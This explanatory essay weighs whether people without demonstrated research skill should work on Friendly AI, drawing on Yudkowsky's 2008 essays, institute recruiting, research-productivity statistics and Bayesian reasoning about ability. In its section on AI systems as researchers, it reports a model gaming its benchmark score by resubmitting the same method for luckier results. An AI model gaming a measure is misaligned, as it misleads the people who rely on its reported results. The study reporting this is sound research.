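# Should people without demonstrated research skill work on Friendly AI?

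## The argument and where it came from

Friendly AI is an older name for artificial intelligence that far exceeds people in ability and reliably acts for their good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought the term into use around 2001. Most researchers now speak of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The terms overlap, but alignment also covers today's systems, not just the very powerful ones Yudkowsky had in mind. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has adopted the newer term too, and describes its work as AI alignment research in a recruiting notice for programmers, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*.

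There is an old argument among people who take Friendly AI seriously that most of them should not do the research, because it needs rare ability and the efforts of those without it would probably be wasted. The argument is usually about people without demonstrated research skill. Demonstrated skill here means finished work, such as a proof, a paper or an experiment, that competent researchers in the area judge to be good. Degrees and high test scores don't count, though both are some evidence of talent. A person can also have the skill without ever having had occasion to show it, and much of the dispute is about how common that is.

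### Yudkowsky's essays of 2008

In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls struggling to explain to a pleasant man, eager to start work on Friendly AI, that the man "didn't have a hope". The man replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anyone to help him. Yudkowsky takes the reply as a sign that people find it hard to distinguish levels of ability above their own, so someone to whom every PhD seems very bright can't see how much further the scale goes. Even the best in the world may be below levels that nobody has reached yet, and Yudkowsky doubts that the best physicist in ancient Greece could have imagined Newton.

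Most of the essay is about a different group, the people who were then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. At an early AGI conference, Yudkowsky had lunch with the head of a funded corporate project. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power, and he turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody had to pass any test to start an AGI project. He was less harsh about the field as a whole, rating the typical conference attendee as an above-average scientist, above the average attendee at a mainstream AI conference but below the field's big names, such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig.

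He explains the gap by selection. In AI's earliest days, people like McCarthy attempted general intelligence because nobody knew it was difficult. By 2008, people of Norvig's calibre knew what they could and could not do, and they made their careers in mainstream AI. Most of those who still announced AGI projects had failed to grasp the difficulty. If the same selection works on volunteers for Friendly AI, then eagerness to start is a mildly bad sign. But that extension needs separate evidence, because people may well volunteer for safety work because they believe the problem is hard and too few people are working on it.

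Yudkowsky also writes that AGI researchers are "not even dangerous, as individuals". He worries about the mob of them, who can learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks until they produce an intelligence much as natural selection did, with about as little precise control over the result. This seems to conflict with the dismissal of the chemist. If ordinary researchers can reach general intelligence by pooling small successes, then people of modest ability can contribute. Yudkowsky's position is consistent only if making AI safe requires, as he believed it does, a precise theory that an accumulation of lucky tricks cannot supply.

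One reader, James, objected in the comments that most innovation comes through gradual improvement, and that for such work fifty people barely able to get a master's degree in chemistry are worth far more than one person as intelligent as Yudkowsky. Another reader asked whether it would really be surprising if the strongest mathematicians or programmers were fifty times as productive as the weakest at developing new techniques. Neither offered data on AI research.

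The essay offers weak evidence. Yudkowsky ranks people by how formidable they seem in conversation or on their websites, and adds that only someone of sufficient level can make the comparison. A reader who sees no difference between the same websites can't use that as evidence against him, because his theory already explains why some readers would see none.

Two days earlier, in *The Level Above Mine* (2008), Yudkowsky had applied the same standard to himself, using E. T. Jaynes, the author of a celebrated treatise on probability theory, as the measure. He asked a friend who was in awe of Jaynes whether he himself gave the same impression, and the friend, with some embarrassment, said no. When he asked another acquaintance, Marcello Herreshoff, to name someone whose native intelligence was substantially greater than Yudkowsky's, Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky allows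 that Conway's mind may have a different specialty, but also that he himself may be "strictly dumber than Conway" and that his talent may never suffice for the problem he has chosen. He makes what he calls a wild guess that levels of ability start to blur together at about one standard deviation above one's own. He also rejects the consoling thought that a less brilliant person can still do important things in a chosen field.

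He carried on anyway. He says he could argue forcefully for his subject but could not yet write out the equations and declare the matter done, which comes close to saying that he lacked demonstrated skill. One of his main reasons for writing, he says, was the hope that a younger and abler reader would overtake him, and he wanted to leave that reader a trail. His conduct fits better with a rule that people who may lack the talent should take that possibility seriously, and do something useful in case it is true, than with a rule that they should stay away.

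### What the Singularity Institute asked of newcomers

The strictest statement of the standard predates both essays. Around 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a guide called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a seed AI being a program that can improve its own design. Readers later recalled that, according to the guide, even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough, and everyone else could donate or try for one of a limited number of places for programmers short of genius. The guide did leave some room for ordinary competence. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes a passage saying that "any decent True Hacker" should be able to understand tasks that separate easily from the deep questions of AI. Kaufman at first took the guide for a parody, and a machine-learning researcher he spoke to thought a crank had written it.

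The old guide also put people off, including some the institute would have liked to hear from. In December 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited people to live and work with the institute's circle, as fifteen readers of the discussion site LessWrong had done the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara. Several commenters said the guide had led them to think the institute had no use for them. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the standard for the final programming team, not for everyone who might work at the institute. He conceded that the guide needed updating, but added that anyone writing to him personally would still do well to mention the International Mathematical Olympiad.

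Salamon asked for much less. Her call listed three basic requirements: a strong ability to get things done, a serious wish to think rationally, and a passion for reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was one of many optional advantages, along with management experience, web design and a legal background. The projects on offer included editing a website, improving the LessWrong wiki, making popular videos and writing academic papers on AI risk. Fellows could even research decision theory and what Salamon called "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The institute paid for room, board and any necessary airfare, but gave no other stipend.

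She wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had failed to get in touch for fear of not being good enough, and she told such people, "Let us be the one to say 'no'." One person who replied, a Swedish software developer, had spent five weeks of his holiday in the 2009 programme. He had worried beforehand that he was nowhere near talented enough, but he worked on a conference website and a forecasting project, and helped with papers by two of the institute's regulars. He then took a programming job in the Bay Area, partly so that he could donate. This is only one participant's own account, but it shows a wide gap between the published standard for researchers and what the institute found useful. The following May the institute published another invitation, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*.

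The argument is about people like the man who asked the readers of LessWrong in June 2012 whether he should try to become an AI researcher. He had dropped out of a doctoral programme in philosophy, was new to programming, and had no demonstrated research skill. He had shown some signs of talent, with a perfect score in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and a place in a national mathematics competition as a teenager. But his middling result in the competition had persuaded him that he was probably not smart enough to be world-class at anything. His main alternative was to use his mathematical ability to earn a high salary and give much of it away.

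Nobody in the discussion told him flatly that he had no hope. A student about to start graduate work in AI said that research depends less on mathematical ability than on using time well and choosing valuable problems. The student recommended reading recent papers until he had an idea, then developing it and submitting the result. Another reader suggested that he offer to work at a nearby university laboratory for a few months at low pay, perhaps ten dollars an hour, and warned that he might have to give up his job to do it. Someone else thought that a computational neuroscience laboratory would be more forgiving of a novice programmer. Another suggestion was a master's degree in computer science, which would be useful even if research did not suit him. Others pointed him to finance, or to the old guide for seed AI programmers. Most of this advice was to try the work on a small scale, where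 failure would do little harm, and to learn things he could also use elsewhere.

One participant told him that the Singularity Institute and its associates were then the only people doing Friendly AI research. The field has since grown a great deal. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research institute founded in July 2022, reports more than 40 staff in a job notice titled *Recruiter*. Newcomers can now demonstrate skill by showing a paper or an experiment to established researchers, which was almost impossible in 2008 because there were hardly any competent researchers to judge the work. But with more people already in the field, one more person of ordinary ability probably makes less difference.

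### The argument in steps

The essays give the argument in pieces. In order, they are these:

1. Useful work on Friendly AI needs rare research ability.
2. A person without demonstrated research skill probably lacks that ability.
3. For such a person, the expected value of trying is therefore lower than that of the best alternative.
4. High stakes do not rescue a small chance of success.
5. So a person without demonstrated research skill should not work on Friendly AI directly.

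The claim about rare ability was one of several points in dispute when critics of MIRI's strategy met its staff in October 2013. MIRI (2014) published the conversation, in which its director, Luke Muehlhauser, said he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" on the technical problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a visiting critic, called this a bit oversimplified because people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the work.

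The claim that an unproven person probably lacks the ability rests on a base rate, the share of a group that has some trait. The claim is strongest where people who have the ability usually get a chance to show it. A lack of good results is strong evidence that a forty-year-old who has spent fifteen years in a research post lacks the ability, but very weak evidence about an undergraduate.

Step 3 does not follow from rarity alone. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Let p be the chance that the person produces something useful, V the worth of that contribution, and A the expected value of the best alternative. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, step 3 is the claim that pV < A. Rare ability makes p small, but the parties to this dispute mostly think that V is enormous, so pV may be large or small. Whether it is less than A also depends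 on the alternative. In *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser suggested one, telling readers that they could do more good as bankers who donate than as researchers, unless they were capable researchers. If the banker's money pays for work on the same problem, higher stakes raise A as well as V, so the size of the stakes alone no longer favours attempting the research oneself.

The point about donations is one way to defend the claim that high stakes do not make up for a small chance. A more radical defense is that a sufficiently tiny probability should never determine a choice, however much is at stake. Someone can accept the first defense and reject the second, and the two need quite different evidence.

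The first of two main replies grants that most unproven people lack the ability, but holds that a few have it and can find out with little time or effort. A reader of the 2008 essay made an early version of this point about the naive programmers on AGI mailing lists, writing that in a few years a small percentage of them may become the technologists who help towards a solution. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* applies the idea much more widely, to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It argues that a plurality of those early in their careers should try technical safety research for a few months, or until they have good first-hand information that it does not suit them. If a trial is that short, the argument against unproven people working on Friendly AI shows at most that they should test their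 ability before committing to the work.

The other reply is that people who cannot do the research can help to identify those who can. Salamon's call was a small example. She thought that looking briefly at an extra application took little effort and that losing a capable applicant was a serious loss, so she did not leave applicants to decide whether they were good enough. This reply is compatible with every premise about ability, since it claims only that people who lack the ability can still contribute something. However, Yudkowsky's point about the levels above one's own is a difficulty for it. A recruiter of middling ability who cannot distinguish the levels above him will not be able to tell an outstanding candidate from a merely good one, unless he can rely on finished work or a contest result.

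## Does the work need rare ability?

The claim that useful work on Friendly AI needs rare ability could mean two things. It could mean that people below some threshold of ability contribute nothing. Yudkowsky seems to have had this in mind when he judged that the eager chemist had no hope. It could also mean that contributions are heavy-tailed, so that a few very large ones make up much of the total. Most people would then contribute something, but not very much.

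The best researchers matter most whether the work has an ability threshold or contributions are merely heavy-tailed, but the two cases differ in what less able people can achieve together. If there is a threshold, a thousand people below it achieve no more than one of them does. If contributions are heavy-tailed, a thousand people who each contribute a thousandth as much as the best researcher will together match that researcher, provided their contributions add up. In the inequality pV < A, a threshold makes the chance p practically zero for most people, while a heavy tail can leave p fairly high and lower the worth V.

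Career advice in the field tends to rely on the weaker claim. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from 2022, says that great work in policy, security or a support role is probably better than mediocre technical work, "because impact is heavy-tailed". That is a reason to work where one is strongest, but it doesn't imply that mediocre technical work is worthless.

### Why research output is so unequal

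Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, noticed in 1926 that the number of authors who publish n papers in a field falls roughly as 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, there are about twenty-five with two and one with ten. If nobody publishes more than a hundred papers, the law implies that authors with ten or more, fewer than 6% of the total, write about 45% of the papers. The law leaves out everyone who tried to do research and published nothing.

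Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, studied the staff of large laboratories, so he could include people who published nothing. He found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider gap than in simpler activities such as running a mile. Zener (1968) describes a typical distribution of this kind, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers. Shockley was a physicist who won a Nobel prize for the transistor and later took up eugenics. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a commentary on his 1957 paper, finds the roots of those views in it, but the paper's arithmetic does not depend on them.

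Shockley's explanation was that a paper requires several largely independent things, and that a person's output is their product. *The Shockley model of academic performance* (2014), a blog post, lists eight: the ability to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, summon the determination to submit the paper, and persist in making changes. Because the factors multiply, someone who is 50% better than another person on all eight would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), compared with 1.5 times as much if the factors were added. A fifty-fold gap needs an advantage of only about 63% on each factor, so in this model people can differ enormously in output without anyone being extraordinary on any single factor.

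The model also shows how a heavy tail and a threshold can occur together. Someone who never submits a paper scores zero on one of the eight factors and so publishes nothing, however good the other seven are. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such processes, gives a series of threshold-like steps as one way to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve and output has a long upper tail. The third of the staff who published nothing may therefore include people who could do most of what research requires. Several of the eight factors have little to do with brilliance, and a colleague could supply some of them.

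But Shockley inferred that the factors multiply from the shape of the distribution, and other processes can produce a similar shape. For example, people who have published a lot get more time, money and assistants, and so publish more. A count of papers also gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one.

### Talent, luck and citations

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, used citations to try to separate ability from luck. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least twenty years, and they checked the results against 24,630 researchers in six other disciplines.

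Their chief finding was that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of that scientist's papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Yet some scientists' papers did consistently better than others', which pure chance could not explain. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

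c = Qp,

where c is a paper's citations after ten years, p is the potential of the project, and Q is a factor peculiar to the scientist. Potential is a matter of luck, and everyone draws it from the same distribution. Q stays the same throughout a career. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least fifty papers, Q changed no more between the earlier and later halves of their work than chance would lead one to expect.

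Writing more papers does little to make up for a low Q. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for the best one to average 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 who writes the same number can expect 250 citations for their best. Doubling their output would add about seven citations to the low-Q scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the high-Q scientist's. This supports the premise, at least if citations measure the right thing.

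But the same estimates attribute about four-fifths of the variation among single papers to luck. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Q + log p, and Sinatra and colleagues put the variance of log Q at 0.21 and that of log p at 0.93. The figures also imply that a scientist who ranks above about 98% of the sample has a Q only two and a half times the median. An advantage of that size on every paper is well worth having, but it is much smaller than we would expect if only a handful of people could do anything useful.

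Both results are hard to apply to newcomers because every physicist in the sample had stayed in the profession for twenty years. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude young scientists who left early with only a few papers. These are the people most like someone without demonstrated research skill, and leaving them out probably narrows the spread of Q. The model also could not reveal a threshold if there were one, because it gives every scientist a Q above zero.

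It is also unclear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues say that it may depend on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, shows that a model in which all scientists are equally able can produce similar results. Earlier work on misprints in reference lists had suggested that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In his simulation, a thousand scientists publish twenty-five papers each, and later authors copy citations to them with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the cited scientist's total citations. In over half the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the twenty-five most cited papers. If citations fell entirely at random, the chance of that would be about 0.2%.

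Simkin also says that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of their curves for the pure-luck model. With the curve corrected, the model with Q still fits better, but by much less. His most telling evidence here is that only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize appear in a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists, and that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is missing from it. Simkin concludes that if Q is talent, it is surely not mathematical talent. This matters for the argument about Friendly AI because those who set the highest standard were looking for mathematical talent above all.

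Simkin has shown that citations alone cannot distinguish ability from reputation, but he has not shown that ability is unimportant. His simulated scientists publish all their papers at once, so the simulation cannot test whether Q stays constant over a career. He also admits that 27% of Abel Prize winners are on the list, against fewer than 1% of all mathematicians, so citations do track merit to some extent. The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes the general point in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, for instance because everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

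Other studies of careers broadly agree. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found that a model multiplying luck by a personal factor fits creative careers better than one based on luck alone, although Sinatra helped devise the original model. According to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), a constant Q describes the differences between scientists but cannot capture how impact changes within a career. None of these studies measures whether a paper solved its problem, and a much-cited paper on AI alignment may do nothing to make AI safer.

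### Geniuses and assistants

Citation studies compare individuals, but commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay argued about teams. One distinguished the modest claim that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would do better than six geniuses from the bolder claim that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than the four geniuses and their assistants. James, who had defended the value of fifty ordinary chemists, replied that passable programmers would contribute whichever claim was true, so the chemist could help once he had learned enough programming. Another commenter accepted the modest claim but rejected the bolder one, being fairly confident that six geniuses would do better than 2,000 passable programmers in most fields in the long run.

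That last position is coherent if assistants multiply what a genius can do. Four geniuses with fifty assistants each would outproduce six without assistants if the help raised each genius's output by more than 50%, or more than 1% per assistant. Assistants without a genius would have nothing to multiply, so on this view a team needs at least one member above the threshold, but the others can be useful even if they are well below it. The chemist may have had no hope of solving the problem but a fair chance of helping someone else solve it faster.

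James suggested using salaries to test how much people differ in ability. He asked whether Google would pay Yudkowsky fifty times as much as its average engineer, and said he did not know whether any pure engineer earned that much. Someone later said that the most creative people are badly underpaid. The reader James was answering had already said that companies hide differences in ability by giving each person the tasks at which that person adds most. That weakens James's test, but it supports his position just as much, because if companies can find tasks at which ordinary programmers add a good deal, a research project might be able to do so too.

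An assistant's usefulness also depends on whether someone has work to delegate and time to supervise it. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, wrote in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that alignment was short of mentors, and advised inexperienced people to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. If mentors are scarce, new assistants may have to compete for the attention of the people they hope to help. The more assistants there already are, the more this weakens the case for adding another.

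### Theory and experiment

How far a team can divide the work depends on the kind of work. The 2022 guide distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and directing good projects, from research contributors, who add value mainly by carrying projects out quickly. In experimental work, contributors don't need a PhD. They need strong programming skills but only moderate research taste, which the guide defines as the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said it would probably want to interview research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Many good programmers could meet that demanding standard, which is far lower than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

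Theoretical research had much less room for contributors. As of May 2022, the guide's author knew of contributor roles at only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center. According to the guide, theoretical leads need exceptionally good judgment because they get so little feedback from reality. Without experiments to expose a bad idea, a theorist may spend years building on it.

Real research is less tidy than this, but a simple calculation shows why ability should matter more when work is hard to check. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and one researcher gets each step right 90% of the time and another 99%. If nobody can check the steps, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for the first researcher and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for the second. If each step can be checked and repeated until it is right, both finish, and the first needs only about 10% more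 attempts than the second.

Ngo writes that success in research is very heavy-tailed, and even more so in alignment theory, because it seems to need exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning and good philosophical intuitions. Yet he also tells newcomers that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start research in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and that coding skill is a much more important prerequisite. These are one experienced researcher's judgments, and he does not support them with data.

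The premise is therefore more plausible for the theoretical work that Yudkowsky wanted in 2008 than for the experimental work that has developed since. Someone who shares his view could answer that experiments on present systems do not address the hard part of the problem, so it hardly matters how many people can do them. Studies of how productivity varies among researchers cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what counts as useful work.

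### AI systems as researchers

The contributor's job has also changed since 2022, because AI systems can now do much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, work on ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

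For each failure, five copies of the model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of the literature, proposed a method for retraining a small language model, and trained it for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then tested the method on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it had closed. The copies shared their results and tried again. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities, and tested the leading methods on another benchmark that the copies had never seen. The top method beat the original model on that benchmark for all ten failures.

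Chen and colleagues compared the AI system with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the AI system found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Each copy of the system cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the system chose its own direction.

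The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The system's winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. The strongest alignment researchers may not have been among the 28. People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks, so the system always had a set measure of improvement. Even with that measure, it cheated in 2.4% of its attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

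Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Opus 4.8 without giving it a score to improve. They gave it the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. It had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of one to six, one got a two and the other a one, both clear rejections.

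The system did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not resolve. Its early hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but it gave them up after small, weak tests. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other it dropped six approaches within fourteen hours and finally argued that the detector it had set out to build could not exist. When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the system added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same failings when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

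Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A stronger model might do better, but they could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

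The results match Shockley's list surprisingly well. The system was good at working on a problem and reasonably good at thinking of an approach, but bad at recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop, writing clearly and profiting from criticism. If AI systems made everyone equal on four of the eight factors, someone who had been 50% better than a rival on all eight would produce about five times as much, instead of 26 times. Less skilled people would then be much closer to the best. But anyone whose whole advantage lay in those four factors would lose it, and the 2022 guide's typical contributor, a strong programmer with moderate research taste, is in that position.

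A less skilled person would also have to notice when the system was wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, and that automated work on them will contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems spot. Everyone could then become confident in a solution that does not work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an expert saw at once that a few failed attempts did not show a detector was impossible. A beginner might well have accepted that conclusion, since the experiments had run properly and the paper looked finished.

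Neither experiment tested whether a person with little research experience, working with one of these systems, does better safety research than the system alone. It is discouraging that ideas from people with far more experience did not improve the runs by Chen and colleagues. But those people supplied only a starting point, for problems that already had a score. They could not look at a weak result and tell the system to start again, which is the help it most needed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

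## What people can infer about their own ability

The argument's second step is that a person without demonstrated research skill probably lacks the ability. The strength of that inference depends on why the person has no record.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of people with research skill produce good finished work if they spend several years in a research post, and that 10% of people without it do so too, through luck or a strong supervisor. Producing nothing good in such a post is then four and a half times as likely for unskilled people (90%) as for skilled people (20%), so it divides a person's odds of having the skill by four and a half. Someone who has never tried research would have no record whether or not they had the skill, so the lack of a record doesn't change their odds. They still have to consider the base rate, but they have no reason to think their chances are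 worse than those of similar people.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. In an online discussion of alignment careers, one participant reported hearing from researchers that less than six months of work is hard to judge, and that one to two years is more realistic. If so, a failed summer project is barely better evidence about a person's ability than no attempt. People can also fail for reasons that are easy to fix, such as never submitting a paper. Never having tried is sometimes a bad sign. Someone who has wanted to do research for ten years and had the time, but never started, may lack the persistence that research needs.

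### What a test result is worth

People without a research record often have some other evidence of their ability, such as an exam result or a colleague's praise. Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence should change their estimate. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the skill, and that a test passes 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the skill and 90 of them pass, while 4,995 of the other 99,900 also pass. So 90 of the 5,085 people who pass have the skill, which means that someone who passes has about a 1.8% chance of having it.

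The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with the skill ÷ pass rate without it).

Here the odds start at 1 to 999, and the test multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18. A second, independent test multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 999, or a chance of about 24%. A third would raise the chance to 85%. One good sign is therefore compatible with the argument against unproven people, but several good signs of different kinds are not.

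For two tests to be independent, unskilled people who pass one must be no more likely than other unskilled people to pass the other. Two timed exams aren't independent, because both reward people who are quick at short questions. Two friends' opinions may not be either, because the same air of confidence may impress both. If half of the unskilled people who pass the first test also pass the second because the tests share a weakness, about 2,500 unskilled people and 81 skilled people pass both. Someone who passes both then has only about a 3% chance of being skilled. A cruder test with different faults would be more useful as the second test. If 70% of skilled people and 10% of the rest passed a small research project, and its errors were unrelated to the exam's, someone who passed both would have about an 11% chance of being skilled.

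The answer also depends on the starting rate, and everyone belongs to many groups whose rates may differ. If one in twenty doctoral students in mathematics has the skill, a student who passes the same test has about a 49% chance of having it, not 1.8%. The narrowest group with a known rate is a sensible starting point, but nobody has measured the rate for alignment research in any group. People can also count the same evidence twice. If the university admitted its doctoral students on their exam results, another good exam result raises a student's chance only slightly above one in twenty.

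The former philosophy student who asked LessWrong for advice in 2012 may have made the opposite mistake when his middling competition result discouraged him. The result was fair evidence that he would not become one of the world's best mathematicians. But he was comparing himself with a highly selected group, and his result was very good relative to everyone his age.

### A dispute about one-in-10,000 ability

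Commenters on LessWrong argued about this kind of inference under the post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). The post replied to Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar who thought that Friendly AI was too vague to study and that computer security was the real problem. Szabo wrote in the comments that law, too, was a better defence than any new philosophy, because it was the work of millions of people at least as smart as Yudkowsky. One participant found this harsh, and the discussion turned to how anyone could know how able Yudkowsky was.

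A sceptic argued that only one person in 10,000 has one-in-10,000 ability, so anyone claiming to have found such a person needs a test with an extremely low rate of false alarms. His arithmetic is right, because reaching even odds from that starting point requires evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the person has the ability as if they don't. Evidence as strong as the test above, with its factor of 18, would leave the chance below 0.2%. The sceptic did not think seeming smart was enough, but he would have accepted several new mathematical proofs, or a new algorithm for a hard problem that other people had tried and failed to solve. The other people's failures matter because they show how rarely someone without the ability succeeds.

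His opponent cited several weak signs of Yudkowsky's ability, including his childhood SAT scores, which the opponent put well above the one-in-10,000 level, his success as a writer, and the impression he had made on philosophers and investors. But these signs are not independent, since a fluent and persuasive person of lesser ability could also win over readers, philosophers and investors. The opponent did not claim that the signs proved research skill. He agreed that Yudkowsky's lack of deep mathematical knowledge was a reason to doubt he would make very unusual progress on AI.

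A commenter also overlooked base rates on a smaller point. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that when he declared a result by his colleague Marcello Herreshoff wrong, he was right perhaps half the time. The commenter said this was no better than chance, but Herreshoff was presumably right far more often than not. If one in ten of Herreshoff's results contained a mistake, an objection from Yudkowsky raised the chance of a mistake from 10% to 50%, so the objection was useful evidence.

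The sceptic distrusted IQ tests too. Another reader asked him what share of people who score at the one-in-10,000 level have at least one-in-5,000 ability. Even if scores and ability had a correlation of 0.9, which he called very generous, he thought the share could be as low as one in fifty.

Whether he was right depends on an assumption about how score and ability are distributed, which can't be tested from a correlation alone. If they are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line), then someone who scores exactly at the one-in-10,000 level is 3.72 standard deviations above the average. Their expected ability is 0.9 times that, or 3.35 standard deviations, which is about the one-in-2,500 level. The chance that their ability reaches the one-in-5,000 level is about one in three. Among everyone who scores at the one-in-10,000 level or higher, about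 half have ability at or above the one-in-5,000 level.

The sceptic was assuming instead that scores might stop predicting anything above the 99th percentile. In that case, a one-in-10,000 scorer is a random member of the top 1% of scorers. People with one-in-5,000 ability are 0.02% of the population, so even if all of them score in the top 1%, they make up only 2% of that group. The overall correlation could still be high, because shuffling the scores at random within the top 1% would lower it only from 0.9 to about 0.899.

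The size of the correlation matters just as much. If it were 0.5, which may be closer to the truth for research skill, the normal model would give a chance of less than 3%, even if the scores remained predictive up to the top of their range.

Tests can also go wrong in ways that their published error rates don't include. *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) takes the standard error of an IQ score to be about five points, so an error of ten points or more should occur only 5% of the time. Yet it also reports constant messages from people whose scores make no sense, though such people are the most likely to write in. Even very rare mistakes matter at the one-in-10,000 level. If one test in 5,000 wrongly produced a score that high, there would be twice as many false geniuses as real ones.

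### What happened to the precocious children

Testing whether scores still predict anything above the 99th percentile requires following people who are all above it. The sceptic's opponent cited the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The study gave the SAT, which is meant for pupils about to leave school, to children who had scored in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests. Because the SAT was harder, it could separate children who had all scored near the maximum on the school tests.

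*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) reported on the study's most able group, who had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part before they were 13. Either score put a child at about the one-in-10,000 level for their age. Ten years later, 320 of them answered a questionnaire (80% of the men and 93% of the women). At about 23, 56% had a doctorate or intended to get one, including 12% who already had one.

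*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed up the same 320 people. By their early thirties, 44% of those who answered the questionnaire had doctorates, counting degrees in law and medicine, compared with about 2% of the general population and 23% of people in the top 1% of ability. People who did badly may have been less likely to answer, but even if none of the non-respondents ever got a doctorate, the rate for the whole group would still be about 37%. By the age of about 38, 49 of the 320 (15%) held patents in science or technology, compared with roughly 1% of Americans. In a separate sample of 259 people who had reached the same level in a programme at Duke University, about 37% had doctorates and 9% held a patent by the age of 40 (Medical Xpress, 2016).

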